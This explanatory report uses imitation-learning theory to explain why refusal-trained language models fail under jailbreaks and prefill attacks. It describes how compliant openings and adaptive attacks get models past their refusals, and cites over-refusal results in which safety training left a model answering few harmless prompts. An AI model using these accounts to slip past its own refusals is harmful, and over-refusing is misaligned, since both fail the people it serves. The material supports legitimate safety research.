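# Exposure bias and on-policy sampling as an explanation for robustness gaps in learned refusal

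## How models are taught to refuse, and what a robustness gap is

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests for help with serious harm. Developers first train a base model to continue text of every kind, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The resulting model usually refuses plain requests for harmful help, but people who try to get around its training often succeed. One of several proposed explanations for this weakness comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system learns a skill by copying an expert. This explanation depends on how a model writes an answer and which partly written answers it sees during training.

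### Answers as paths through prefixes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the text on which the next step depends. The prompt plus the part of the answer written so far is the *prefix*, or state. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of a whole answer under the model $\pi$ is then a product of next-token probabilities:

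$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer is one path through a very large tree, with the prompt at the root and a branch for each possible next token. Suppose a model begins 99% of its answers to some harmful request with "I cannot" and 1% with "Sure". Those figures describe only the root, and what follows "Sure" depends on distributions further down the tree. The model could therefore refuse 99% of the time and still comply whenever it starts with "Sure".

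*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) defines the *recovery probability* as the chance that a model still ends in a refusal when it continues from a given *compliant prefix* (an opening that has begun to go along with a harmful request). Mathematically, a model that refuses almost every time from an empty answer could have any recovery probability at such a prefix. In a real network, the same weights produce the distributions at every prefix, so training at one prefix also changes behaviour at others, by an amount that has to be measured.

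### Three training objectives and where their signal falls

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of fixed, pre-written answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write its loss as a sum over token positions, here for a single reference answer $y^*$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Every term in the loss conditions on a prefix of the reference answer. If the reference is "I cannot help with that", the loss trains the model on what should follow the prompt, "I", "I cannot", and each later prefix. No term covers what should follow "Sure, here is". Ordinary reference answers are unlikely to include this case because, as Qi and colleagues observe, people writing example answers do not naturally start to help with a request and then refuse it.

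In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the answers itself and a reward function scores them. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

$$J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the expected reward over the model's own samples. The second penalises drift away from the starting model $\pi_0$, with a strength set by $\beta$. The reward signal therefore covers only prefixes that the model wrote, good or bad. It is coarse, since one score covers the whole answer. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, draws several answers to the same prompt. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and applies the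 difference to every token of that answer. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal at that step.

On-policy distillation keeps the model's own samples but replaces the single score with a target at every token. The model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a second model (the teacher) supplies its own next-token distribution at each prefix of it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general version in which the measure of disagreement is a free choice. With the choice that later work most often makes, the loss is

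$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Some versions average over the positions instead of adding them up.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning (RL) is like playing games without a coach and learning only who won. Imitating a teacher's finished answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will seldom reach. When the novice plays, one early mistake leads to less and less familiar positions, a problem known as compounding error. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

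The teacher's grade has limits that matter for refusal. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) lists three ways to compute it in practice, which compare the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary, over the $k$ tokens that the student rates highest, or over only the token that the student sampled. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports training with $k$ set to only 16. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that a low grade for the sampled token makes that token less likely without identifying a good replacement. A token that the teacher prefers but the student gives almost no probability gets little direct help, and the first word of a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer may well be such a token. The teacher might also continue a harmful answer that the student has started, in which case matching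 the teacher trains the student to comply.

### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens, it is $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. The teacher and student distributions might differ at a prefix where the teacher gives a refusing token probability 0.99 and a complying token 0.01, while the student gives each 0.5.

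Forward KL, written KL(teacher ‖ student), weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives little probability to a token the teacher is likely to produce. In the example it is 0.64 (using natural logarithms), because the student already gives the refusing token a fair amount of probability.

Reverse KL puts the student first and weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large where the student gives high probability to a token the teacher would almost never produce. Here it is 1.61, because the student gives half its probability to the complying token.

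SFT amounts to minimising forward KL on reference prefixes, while on-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL on the student's own prefixes. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue that these choices are paired by habit and can be made independently. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics in all four combinations. Switching from the teacher's prefixes to the student's raised accuracy by an average of 1.80 percentage points across all settings and 3.55 points when training used answers of up to 4,096 tokens, so the runs limited to 128 tokens gained almost nothing. Switching from forward to reverse KL raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points but made the answers less varied.

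These results are about mathematics, and applying them to refusal would require further evidence. They do show why any comparison of SFT with RL is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues explain that maximising the RL objective is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to an ideal policy, so switching from SFT to RL changes the direction of the divergence, the source of the prefixes and the density of the signal all at once. The imitation-learning explanation concerns only the source of the prefixes.

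### On-policy data, off-policy data and preference pairs

*On-policy* data consists of answers sampled from the current model. Answers from any other source are *off-policy*, including, under Song and Zheng's strict definition, answers from an earlier copy of the same model. Rescoring those older answers changes their grades but not their prefixes, so they remain off-policy. *Offline* is a separate property that describes learning from a fixed collection of answers, whatever their source.

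Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually sits on the offline, off-policy side. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on human preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no RL. Each example pairs a preferred answer $y_c$ with a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

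Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model. DPO trains the model on the prefixes of both stored answers. When the rejected answer is harmful, these include some compliant prefixes, which ordinary SFT on refusals does not cover. At those prefixes, the loss pushes the model away from one stored continuation, but it does not specify that a refusal should come next.

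In standard practice, DPO and RL train on answers from different sources. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) contrasts DPO, which uses static, pre-generated data, with PPO, an RL algorithm that trains on answers from the current model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes the usual DPO data as "purely offline and off-policy" before analysing variants that sample new answers during training.

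Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using either stored or freshly generated answers. This is a cleaner comparison than SFT against RL because the loss stays the same. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with answers the starting model had generated in advance, and to 58.9% when the model in training wrote new ones every 100 updates. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the win rate was 53.2% with the stored answers and 83.1% with fresh answers at every update. On these tasks, then, even a model's own answers were much less useful for training once they were out of date, but neither test measured refusal.

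### Measuring refusal under attack

A *jailbreak* is a change to a prompt that keeps its harmful purpose and gets the model to assist. Researchers usually measure an attack by its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues, for instance, used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. They call the same share the *harmfulness rate* when there is no attack.

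In the *prefill test*, the tester leaves the prompt alone and fixes the first tokens of the answer, for example the first ten tokens of a known harmful one, then lets the model continue. This is a practical attack wherever users can control how an answer starts. It is also the most direct way to test whether a model switches to refusing after a compliant prefix. A low ASR on this test does not necessarily mean a high recovery probability, since a model can also stop early or produce nonsense, which counts as neither harm nor refusal.

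An ASR depends on the attack as much as on the model. A *static attack* uses a fixed set of prompts, identical for every model, whereas an *adaptive attack* is optimised against the model being tested. A model may do well on a static set because its training covered similar prompts, but an attacker who can search for new ones may still succeed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that when an attack never succeeds in their tests, this means only that the search found no weakness, and a longer search or different random choices might find one.

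A low ASR also means little without a figure for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Training can bring a model close to this. Akhondzadeh and colleagues put Llama-3-8B-Instruct through three rounds of SFT on refusals to attacked prompts. Afterwards, none of the attacks they tested succeeded on the requests used in training, but the share of XSTest questions the model answered fell from 80% to 3.6%. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous.

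Two models show a *robustness gap* on these measures when they refuse plain harmful requests equally often but differ under attack. The same paper compares two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that have such a gap. One was trained with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses fixed reference answers to a wide range of attacked prompts. The other was trained with the paper's own method, which uses answers that the model itself writes under attack. When the unmodified requests were sampled repeatedly, each model gave a harmful answer to 1% of them. At least one of the main attacks succeeded on 44% of requests with the DAT model and on 14% with the other. The second model also answered fewer of the XSTest prompts (31.2% against 50.0%), so some of its advantage may come from a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious.

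This report examines the hypothesis that robustness gaps come from *exposure bias*, the mismatch between the reference prefixes a model trains on and the prefixes it writes itself in use. Supervised refusal data contains only ideal answers, so it has no examples of a model starting to comply and then refusing. If the hypothesis is right, training on the model's own samples would provide a training signal at the compliant prefixes it reaches, and so raise its recovery probability under attack.

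## The argument from imitation learning, step by step

The exposure-bias hypothesis comes from research on teaching machines to drive or play games by example. An expert performs a task many times, and a learner trains on records of what the expert did in each state. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats every recorded state as a separate prediction problem in which the expert's action is the right answer. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text, with the next token as the action.

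### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a trained learner departs from the expert's choice in a fraction $e$ of the states that the expert visits. If the learner stayed on the expert's path, it would make about $eT$ mistakes in a full run. Once it leaves that path, the estimate no longer holds, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra loss can grow with the square of $T$.

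Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of state that the records contain and the error rate $e$ still applies. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most $eT$. After that mistake, the learner may enter states that appear nowhere in the records, and its training gives no assurance about what it does there. In the worst case it pays the full cost on every remaining step, which comes to at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

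$$\text{extra cost} \le eT \times T = eT^2$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.2 and the expected extra cost is at most 40, out of a maximum of 200. A learner can reach this bound if all its errors fall on the first step. A 20% error rate on the first step and perfect imitation afterwards average to an error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps. If the learner never recovers from a bad first step, it loses all 200 steps in a fifth of its runs. If the same errors are spread evenly over the run, the worst-case expected extra cost is about 19.

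*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, and errs at rate $e$ when the previous item is correct. When it runs on its own predictions, one mistake leads to others. For $e = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the example's formula gives about 18 wrong items, compared with 0.2 when the learner is always given the correct previous item.

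### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state it reached with the correct action. The trainer adds these labelled states to the existing data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the cycle, finally keeping the version that does best in validation. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a kart in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

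The bound for this kind of training uses an error rate measured on the learner's own states. It also needs a second quantity, $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound, start with a run in which the expert takes every step, then let the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all of them. Each replacement adds at most $u$, and only when the learner errs at that step. Adding up the $T$ replacements gives

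$$\text{extra cost} \le u \, e \, T$$

With the same numbers, the bound is now $0.2u$ instead of 40, which is a large improvement only if $u$ is small. A driver who has drifted towards the verge can usually steer back within a few steps, so $u$ is a small constant. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as 200, and the bound is 40 again.

The comparison also assumes that $e$ is 0.001 in both cases, although the two error rates are measured on different states. A learner imitating the expert in more varied situations may well make more errors. The full guarantee for DAgger accounts for this by using the error of the best single policy across all the states collected. The number of training rounds the guarantee requires grows with $uT$.

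### The same argument for refusal

Each part of the imitation problem has a counterpart in refusal training:

| Imitation learning | Refusal training |
|---|---|
| State | Prefix |
| Action | Next token |
| Expert's records | Stored refusals |
| Mistake | A token that begins a compliant opening |
| State outside the records | Compliant prefix |
| Cost | 1 if the finished answer is harmful, otherwise 0 |

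A language model moves to its next state just by adding a token to the text, so collecting the states it reaches on its own is much easier than it is for a robot. Finding an equivalent of the expert is harder. A human driver can say what to do when the car is halfway off the road, but stored refusals don't show how to continue a response that has already begun to comply, so DAgger needs a person or a teacher model to supply that label.

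*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates the quadratic and linear bounds for language-model agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It also describes a relative of DAgger called AggreVaTe, in which the learner performs the first part of a run and the teacher completes it. For refusal, the model would write a compliant opening and the teacher would write the refusal that follows.

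*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger suits LLM agents poorly. DAgger relies on an expert who can judge each state immediately and label it reliably, but many of an agent's actions turn out to be right or wrong only later, and the teacher makes mistakes too. The delay seems to be less of a problem for refusal, since the request and a few words of the answer often show whether the answer will be harmful. The teacher's mistakes are just as much of a problem, since a teacher may itself continue a harmful answer.

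### Recovery probability in numbers

Let $c$ be the chance that an answer begins with a compliant opening, and $r$ the recovery probability from there. If every other opening leads to a refusal, and every answer that fails to recover is harmful, then

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = c\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose a model gives a compliant opening to 1% of its answers to a plain harmful request and has $r = 0.05$. It then fails 0.95% of the time. An attack that raises the chance of a compliant opening to 60% raises the failure rate to 57%. For a second model with the same openings but $r = 0.9$, the failure rate under attack is only 6%. These illustrative figures can be set beside the prefill test, where the tester supplies the compliant opening and $c$ is 1:

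| Situation | Chance of a compliant opening | Failure rate, $r = 0.05$ | Failure rate, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 0.95% | 0.1% |
| Under attack | 60% | 57% | 6% |
| Prefill test | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Both models refuse plain requests more than 99% of the time, so a test with one sample per request would hardly distinguish them, but repeated sampling would. Over 100 independent samples of the plain request, the first model gives at least one harmful answer with probability 61.5%, and the second with probability 9.5%. However, better recovery is a weaker defence against an attacker who can keep trying. At a 6% failure rate under attack, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds with probability 99.8%.

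The single number $r$ is a simplification, because recovery differs from one compliant prefix to another. As Akhondzadeh and colleagues write it, the recovery probability at a prefix $w$ is an average over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$r(x, w) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, w)\; r(x, w \oplus v)$$

where $w \oplus v$ is the prefix with $v$ added. A model can therefore turn back at any later token, and small chances add up. If it had a 1% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the next 200 tokens, its recovery probability would be 87%. Many of those refusals would come too late to be useful, after the model had already given much of the harmful content.

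The formula also depends on the prompt $x$, which an attack changes. The attack can raise the chance of a compliant opening, favour the openings from which the model seldom recovers, and lower the chance of recovery from a given opening. The calculation above, in which the attack changed only $c$, is the most favourable case for a model that recovers well on plain requests.

### Length matters less than coverage

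The classical bound contains $T$ twice, once for the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen and once for the number of steps that mistake can affect. Neither factor applies well to refusal. A model usually settles whether to comply or refuse in its first few tokens, so the relevant mistake is likely at perhaps five steps, even in a 200-token answer. The answer is also judged once as a whole, so a harmful answer of 400 tokens counts the same as one of 100.

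When each answer is judged only as harmful or not, behaviour cloning raises the chance of a harmful answer by at most the chance of making any mistake, which is at most $eT$. DAgger's bound also grows linearly with $T$, but it is multiplied by $u$, which here can be no larger than 1. This factor is the increase in the chance of a harmful answer caused by one wrong token when the expert writes everything after it. If the expert would otherwise have refused, $u$ is one minus the expert's recovery probability. If the expert recovers from 90% of compliant prefixes, $u$ is 0.1 and a bound of 0.2 falls to 0.02. If it recovers from 5%, $u$ is 0.95 and the bound falls only to 0.19. For refusal, the gain from labelling the model's own states therefore depends much more on how often the expert recovers than on the length of the answer.

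A larger difference between the two settings is how the model reaches unfamiliar states. In the classical problem, the learner drifts into them through its own small errors, so a low error rate keeps them rare. An attacker searches for prompts that lead to those states, or puts the model in one directly with a prefill attack. A 1% chance of a compliant opening on ordinary prompts therefore offers little protection against someone who can choose the prompt. The missing coverage of compliant prefixes is thus the part of the argument that applies best to refusal.

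### The model's own states do not require rewards

DAgger and RL both train on what the learner does, but the argument for DAgger does not carry over directly to RL, because DAgger has an expert who gives the right action at each state and RL has only a score. DAgger's closest counterpart among the methods for language models is on-policy distillation, with the teacher as the expert. In RL, the model has to produce a recovery by chance before a reward can reinforce it. From a prefix with $r = 0.05$, about one sample in 20 would recover. How often RL reaches such prefixes is a separate empirical question.

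DAgger also retrains on all the states from earlier rounds. Most of that data is strictly off-policy, yet the guarantee still holds. The argument supports training on the states a learner is likely to reach, whichever loss is used. It gives no reason to prefer reverse KL, since DAgger can use an ordinary supervised loss on the expert's labels. A safety recovery example, in which a stored refusal follows a stored harmful opening, covers some of the same states without any sampling from the model. Its effectiveness should depend on how closely the stored openings resemble the ones that arise under attack.

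### Imitation without compounding errors

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged the quadratic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, can avoid compounding errors altogether. The older analysis counts mistakes step by step. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, their analysis instead uses the probability $\rho$ that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run.

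This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The analysis can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's at no cost. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's shortfall is at most $R\rho$, however badly it behaves after the first disagreement. Minimising the logarithmic loss is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation over whole runs, and standard statistical results limit the error of such an estimate in terms of the number of demonstrations $n$. Together these steps give, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

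$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent. The length $T$ does not appear. If $R$ is 1, the logarithm is 20, and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.6%, whether an answer has 20 tokens or 2,000.

The older bound still holds, and a learner with $e = 0.001$ on a 200-step task can still incur an extra cost of 40. The new result is that, with enough demonstrations, training with the logarithmic loss keeps the chance of *any* mistake in a run low, so $e$, the error rate per step, has to fall as runs get longer.

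This depends on four conditions. The expert's policy must be among those the learner can represent. The learner must share its parameters across steps, as a transformer does, or $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. The total reward must stay within a fixed range, and the demonstrations must come from the same environment in which the learner will act. A fifth assumption, that the expert is deterministic, mainly affects how fast the shortfall shrinks as $n$ grows. If the expert varies its answers, as people who write refusals do, the shortfall can shrink with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

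Foster and colleagues also showed that access to the expert during training gives no general advantage under these conditions. They built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the expert can easily recover from any single mistake. Even on this task, no method that queries the expert on the learner's states can beat the general rate for behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor.

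In their experiments, they varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. The learner's shortfall hardly changed with length for the walker and shrank somewhat for the game. They also trained a small transformer to complete strings of brackets by imitating another transformer of the same design, and its shortfall rose with the length of the string. They attribute the rise to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and a measure based on the size of the expert's weights did grow with length. That explanation is consistent with their theory, but the one language task still did not show the flat curve found for the walker.

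Their paper also describes a two-step task in which querying the expert helps a great deal, and this case is more relevant to refusal than the quadratic bound. The expert's behaviour at the first step is very complicated, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated first step, which can require arbitrarily many demonstrations. DAgger can learn the correction from a handful of runs without learning the first step.

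Refusal may have the same structure. It is difficult to recognise harmful intent in every possible disguised prompt, but the evidence is much plainer once the model has begun to write out a dangerous procedure. Training on the model's own compliant openings could then help even if every relevant decision fell within ten tokens. This is an analogy with a constructed example, so it gives a reason to expect a benefit but doesn't show how large it would be.

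### When the model cannot match the expert

Foster and colleagues' first condition is also the most doubtful one for language models. A model may be too small to represent the process that produced its training text, and a small student may be unable to match a large teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, known as *misspecification*. Foster and Block are among its authors, so the paper extends the earlier result more than it disputes it.

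They measure how far a model's whole answers are from the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and cannot exceed 2. Suppose the best model available lies at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$. Even with unlimited data, training with the logarithmic loss can select a model whose distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 T$, so the error again depends on length. For $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, this distance is about 0.2, ignoring constants.

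In a hypothetical comparison, model A imitates the expert perfectly on 99.9% of prompts and is badly wrong on the rest, with an extra loss of 1 at each of 200 tokens. Its average extra loss is 0.2 per answer. Model B is slightly wrong on every prompt, with an extra loss of 0.0009 per token, or 0.18 per answer. Minimizing the training loss therefore favors B, although A gives the right kind of answer almost every time and B's small errors accumulate over the length of each answer.

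Rohatgi and colleagues found a statistical method that avoids the problem, but it is impractical for large networks because it compares every candidate model with every other over whole answers. They also proved that, in the worst case, methods that build up a model one step at a time cannot avoid a factor of order $T$. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm that learns only from sampled answers can do much better, even for a simplified type of language model.

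This reply restores the concern about length but does not show that on-policy data removes it. The proof for step-by-step methods covers some that train on the learner's own states, including a predecessor of DAgger that fits a separate policy for each step. The paper leaves open whether the result applies to other interactive methods. Its worst case is also delicate, because the best available model in that construction differs from the expert by only $2^{-T}$.

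Experiments give DAgger somewhat more support. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared it with behaviour cloning on control tasks in which the learner observes only part of the state. Errors grew strongly with task length under behaviour cloning and more weakly under DAgger, probably because the DAgger learner could recover from its mistakes. The paper suggests that the more fundamental cause is misspecification, meaning that the learner cannot match the expert, because Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where it could. Refusing a disguised prompt resembles a partly observed task, since the person who labels the request as harmful may know its purpose while the model has only the disguised wording.

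The conditions also fail when the expert makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a direct answer to Foster and colleagues, proves that a learner trained on fixed, noisy demonstrations can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with sequence length to compete with a noise-free expert. A new variant of on-policy distillation needs only polynomial growth, and it also did better than behaviour cloning in the paper's experiments on synthetic and natural-language tasks. The result is most relevant to long chains of reasoning. Refusal datasets surely contain some wrong labels, but exponential growth matters much less when the decision to refuse takes five tokens.

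### Which conditions an attack breaks

Two of Foster and colleagues' conditions still hold under attack. A transformer still shares its parameters across steps, and the cost of an answer lies between 0 and 1. Another condition, that the model can represent a suitable expert, may not hold. Such an expert would have to refuse every disguised harmful request and still answer the harmless requests that look similar, and a model of limited size might manage only an approximation.

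An attack breaks the requirement that training and use share the same environment. The guarantee covers only average behaviour over prompts drawn from the training distribution. A model that behaves like the expert on 99.9% of those prompts could still fail on all of the remaining 0.1%, and an attacker would look for those. Optimised attacks may also use character strings that would almost never occur in ordinary training prompts, and the average gives no information about how the model behaves on them.

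For the prefill test, the proof fails at a different step. It relies on the learner and the expert having written the same text until their first disagreement, and it counts the run as lost after that. In a prefill attack, the text already contains the disagreement when the model begins to write. The bound does not cover what happens next, so a model can satisfy it whether it always recovers or never does. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a related result, that training on fixed reference answers can leave recovery undetermined.

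But DAgger's guarantee has the same weakness. It applies to the states that a learner reaches on the training task, and an attacker can change the task. If a model gives a compliant opening to 1% of plain requests, 10,000 sampled answers to plain requests will contain about 100 such openings. Training on those samples would protect against an attack only if the model also learned to recover after other prompts and other openings. Training on attacked prompts lets the model reach more of the relevant states, but someone has to find the attacks first. For example, Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which one highly informative state lies off the usual path. DAgger gains nothing from that state because neither the expert nor an ordinary learner visits it, whereas a method that deliberately seeks it out learns the task almost at once.

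## Translation and open-ended text: how large exposure bias proved to be

In 2015, two groups of researchers worked on the problem of neural text generators having to continue from text they had generated themselves. These models were then used mostly for captions, summaries and translations. Both groups wanted to expose a model to its own mistakes during training, but they used different training signals.

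### Two early remedies

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced some of the reference words that a model reads during training with the model's own guesses. Before each prediction, a weighted coin flip decides whether the model reads the true previous word or its own guess. The coin nearly always selects the true word early in training, when the guesses are close to random, and selects the model's guess more often as training continues.

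On an image-captioning test, scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. In a control run, replacing the model's guesses with random words gave 29.2, so some of the gain came simply from adding noise. In another, always training on the model's own words gave only 11.2.

Scheduled sampling also has a flaw that matters for refusal. The model may read its own word, but the next word it has to predict still comes from the reference. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which gave exposure bias its name, illustrates this with the reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", scheduled sampling trains it to write "walk" a second time. With the stored refusal "I cannot help with that", the method could replace "I" with "Sure" and then train the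 model to continue with "cannot", so the model would see a compliant prefix without learning a sensible way to return to refusing.

Ranzato and colleagues' sequence-level training replaces the word-by-word target with one score for the whole sentence the model writes, such as its BLEU score against the reference. REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, uses that score to adjust the probabilities of the words the model chose. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, an untrained model would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding, so training starts with a model trained on reference sentences and gradually moves to the model's own predictions. The method beat the word-by-word methods on summarisation, translation and captioning when every model picked its most probable next word at each step.

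Neither paper isolated the harm done by the mismatch, because scheduled sampling also added noise and sequence-level training also optimised the evaluation metric.

### Real prefixes against self-written ones

He, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the harm directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), published in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles by ordinary next-word prediction, then had it continue either real text or text it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the real prefixes should have produced clearly better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the prefix.

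The advantage was about 1% or less on standard text-quality scores, and it changed little as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters scored the two kinds of continuation within 0.04 points of each other for quality on a scale from 0 to 5. The gap was larger for consistency with the preceding text, at 0.11 to 0.13 points, although a continuation of a poor prefix is at a disadvantage on that rating.

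Replacing 30% of the tokens in a real prefix with random ones had a larger effect, lowering the quality score by about 10%. But the effect faded as the model generated more text, which He and colleagues call *self-recovery*. They suggest that it keeps small errors from building up.

One of their printed samples shows how limited the recovery can be. The prompt began with the opening of an article about an air vice marshal, followed by a long run of random words. The model continued in more or less readable English, but it lost the original subject and wrote about the death of a political party's vice president.

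The paper admits a related weakness in its measures. A model that chose every word without looking at the earlier ones would have no exposure bias and would pass the test easily, but it would write nonsense. Removing exposure bias therefore doesn't necessarily improve the output. ScratchGAN, a model trained without reference prefixes, did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, but its developers acknowledge that it generated worse text than an ordinary language model.

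### Errors over hundreds of tokens

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each and let it write continuations of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia collection served as the expert. At each position, the researchers measured how far the model's next-token distribution was from the expert's. They compared the total error along the model's own text with the total expected if the error per token had stayed at its level on real text.

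With plain sampling, the model's total error was 39% above that baseline. The excess was 61% when the model always picked the most probable token, which often made it repeat the same sentence over and over. It was 25% when the sampling settings raised the chance of picking unlikely tokens. How tokens are picked doesn't affect how well a model predicts real text, so Arora and colleagues attribute these differences to the prefixes each method produces.

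They describe the growth in error as near-quadratic, which matches the shape of the classical bound. But the measured totals were only about 1.25 to 1.7 times the baseline, while the bound allows several hundred times the baseline for a text of several hundred tokens.

Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text, is a weak indicator of this kind of error. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on real prefixes, but only 0.40 on prefixes the model had generated. A low loss on held-out refusals could be an equally weak indicator of what a model does after it has started to comply.

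The 39% excess and the 1% loss are hard to compare because the two papers measured different things. He and colleagues scored short continuations, mostly of 20 tokens, with measures that have an upper limit. Arora and colleagues summed KL divergence, which has no upper limit, over much longer texts, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can account for much of the total. Their expert also had extra training on Wikipedia that the tested model lacked, which may have added to the excess.

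### Hallucinated translations

A translation has to match its source sentence, so a tester can check whether fluent output is also correct. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text, IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. They then fine-tuned the models with Minimum Risk Training, a sequence-level method. The model samples four translations of each source sentence, and training moves probability towards the ones closest to the reference.

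Bilingual annotators counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated a line from the Koran about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines", which resembles text from a medicine leaflet. Outside the medical domain, Minimum Risk Training reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. On medical text, the original models hallucinated in 1% to 2% of cases, and Minimum Risk Training left translation quality essentially unchanged.

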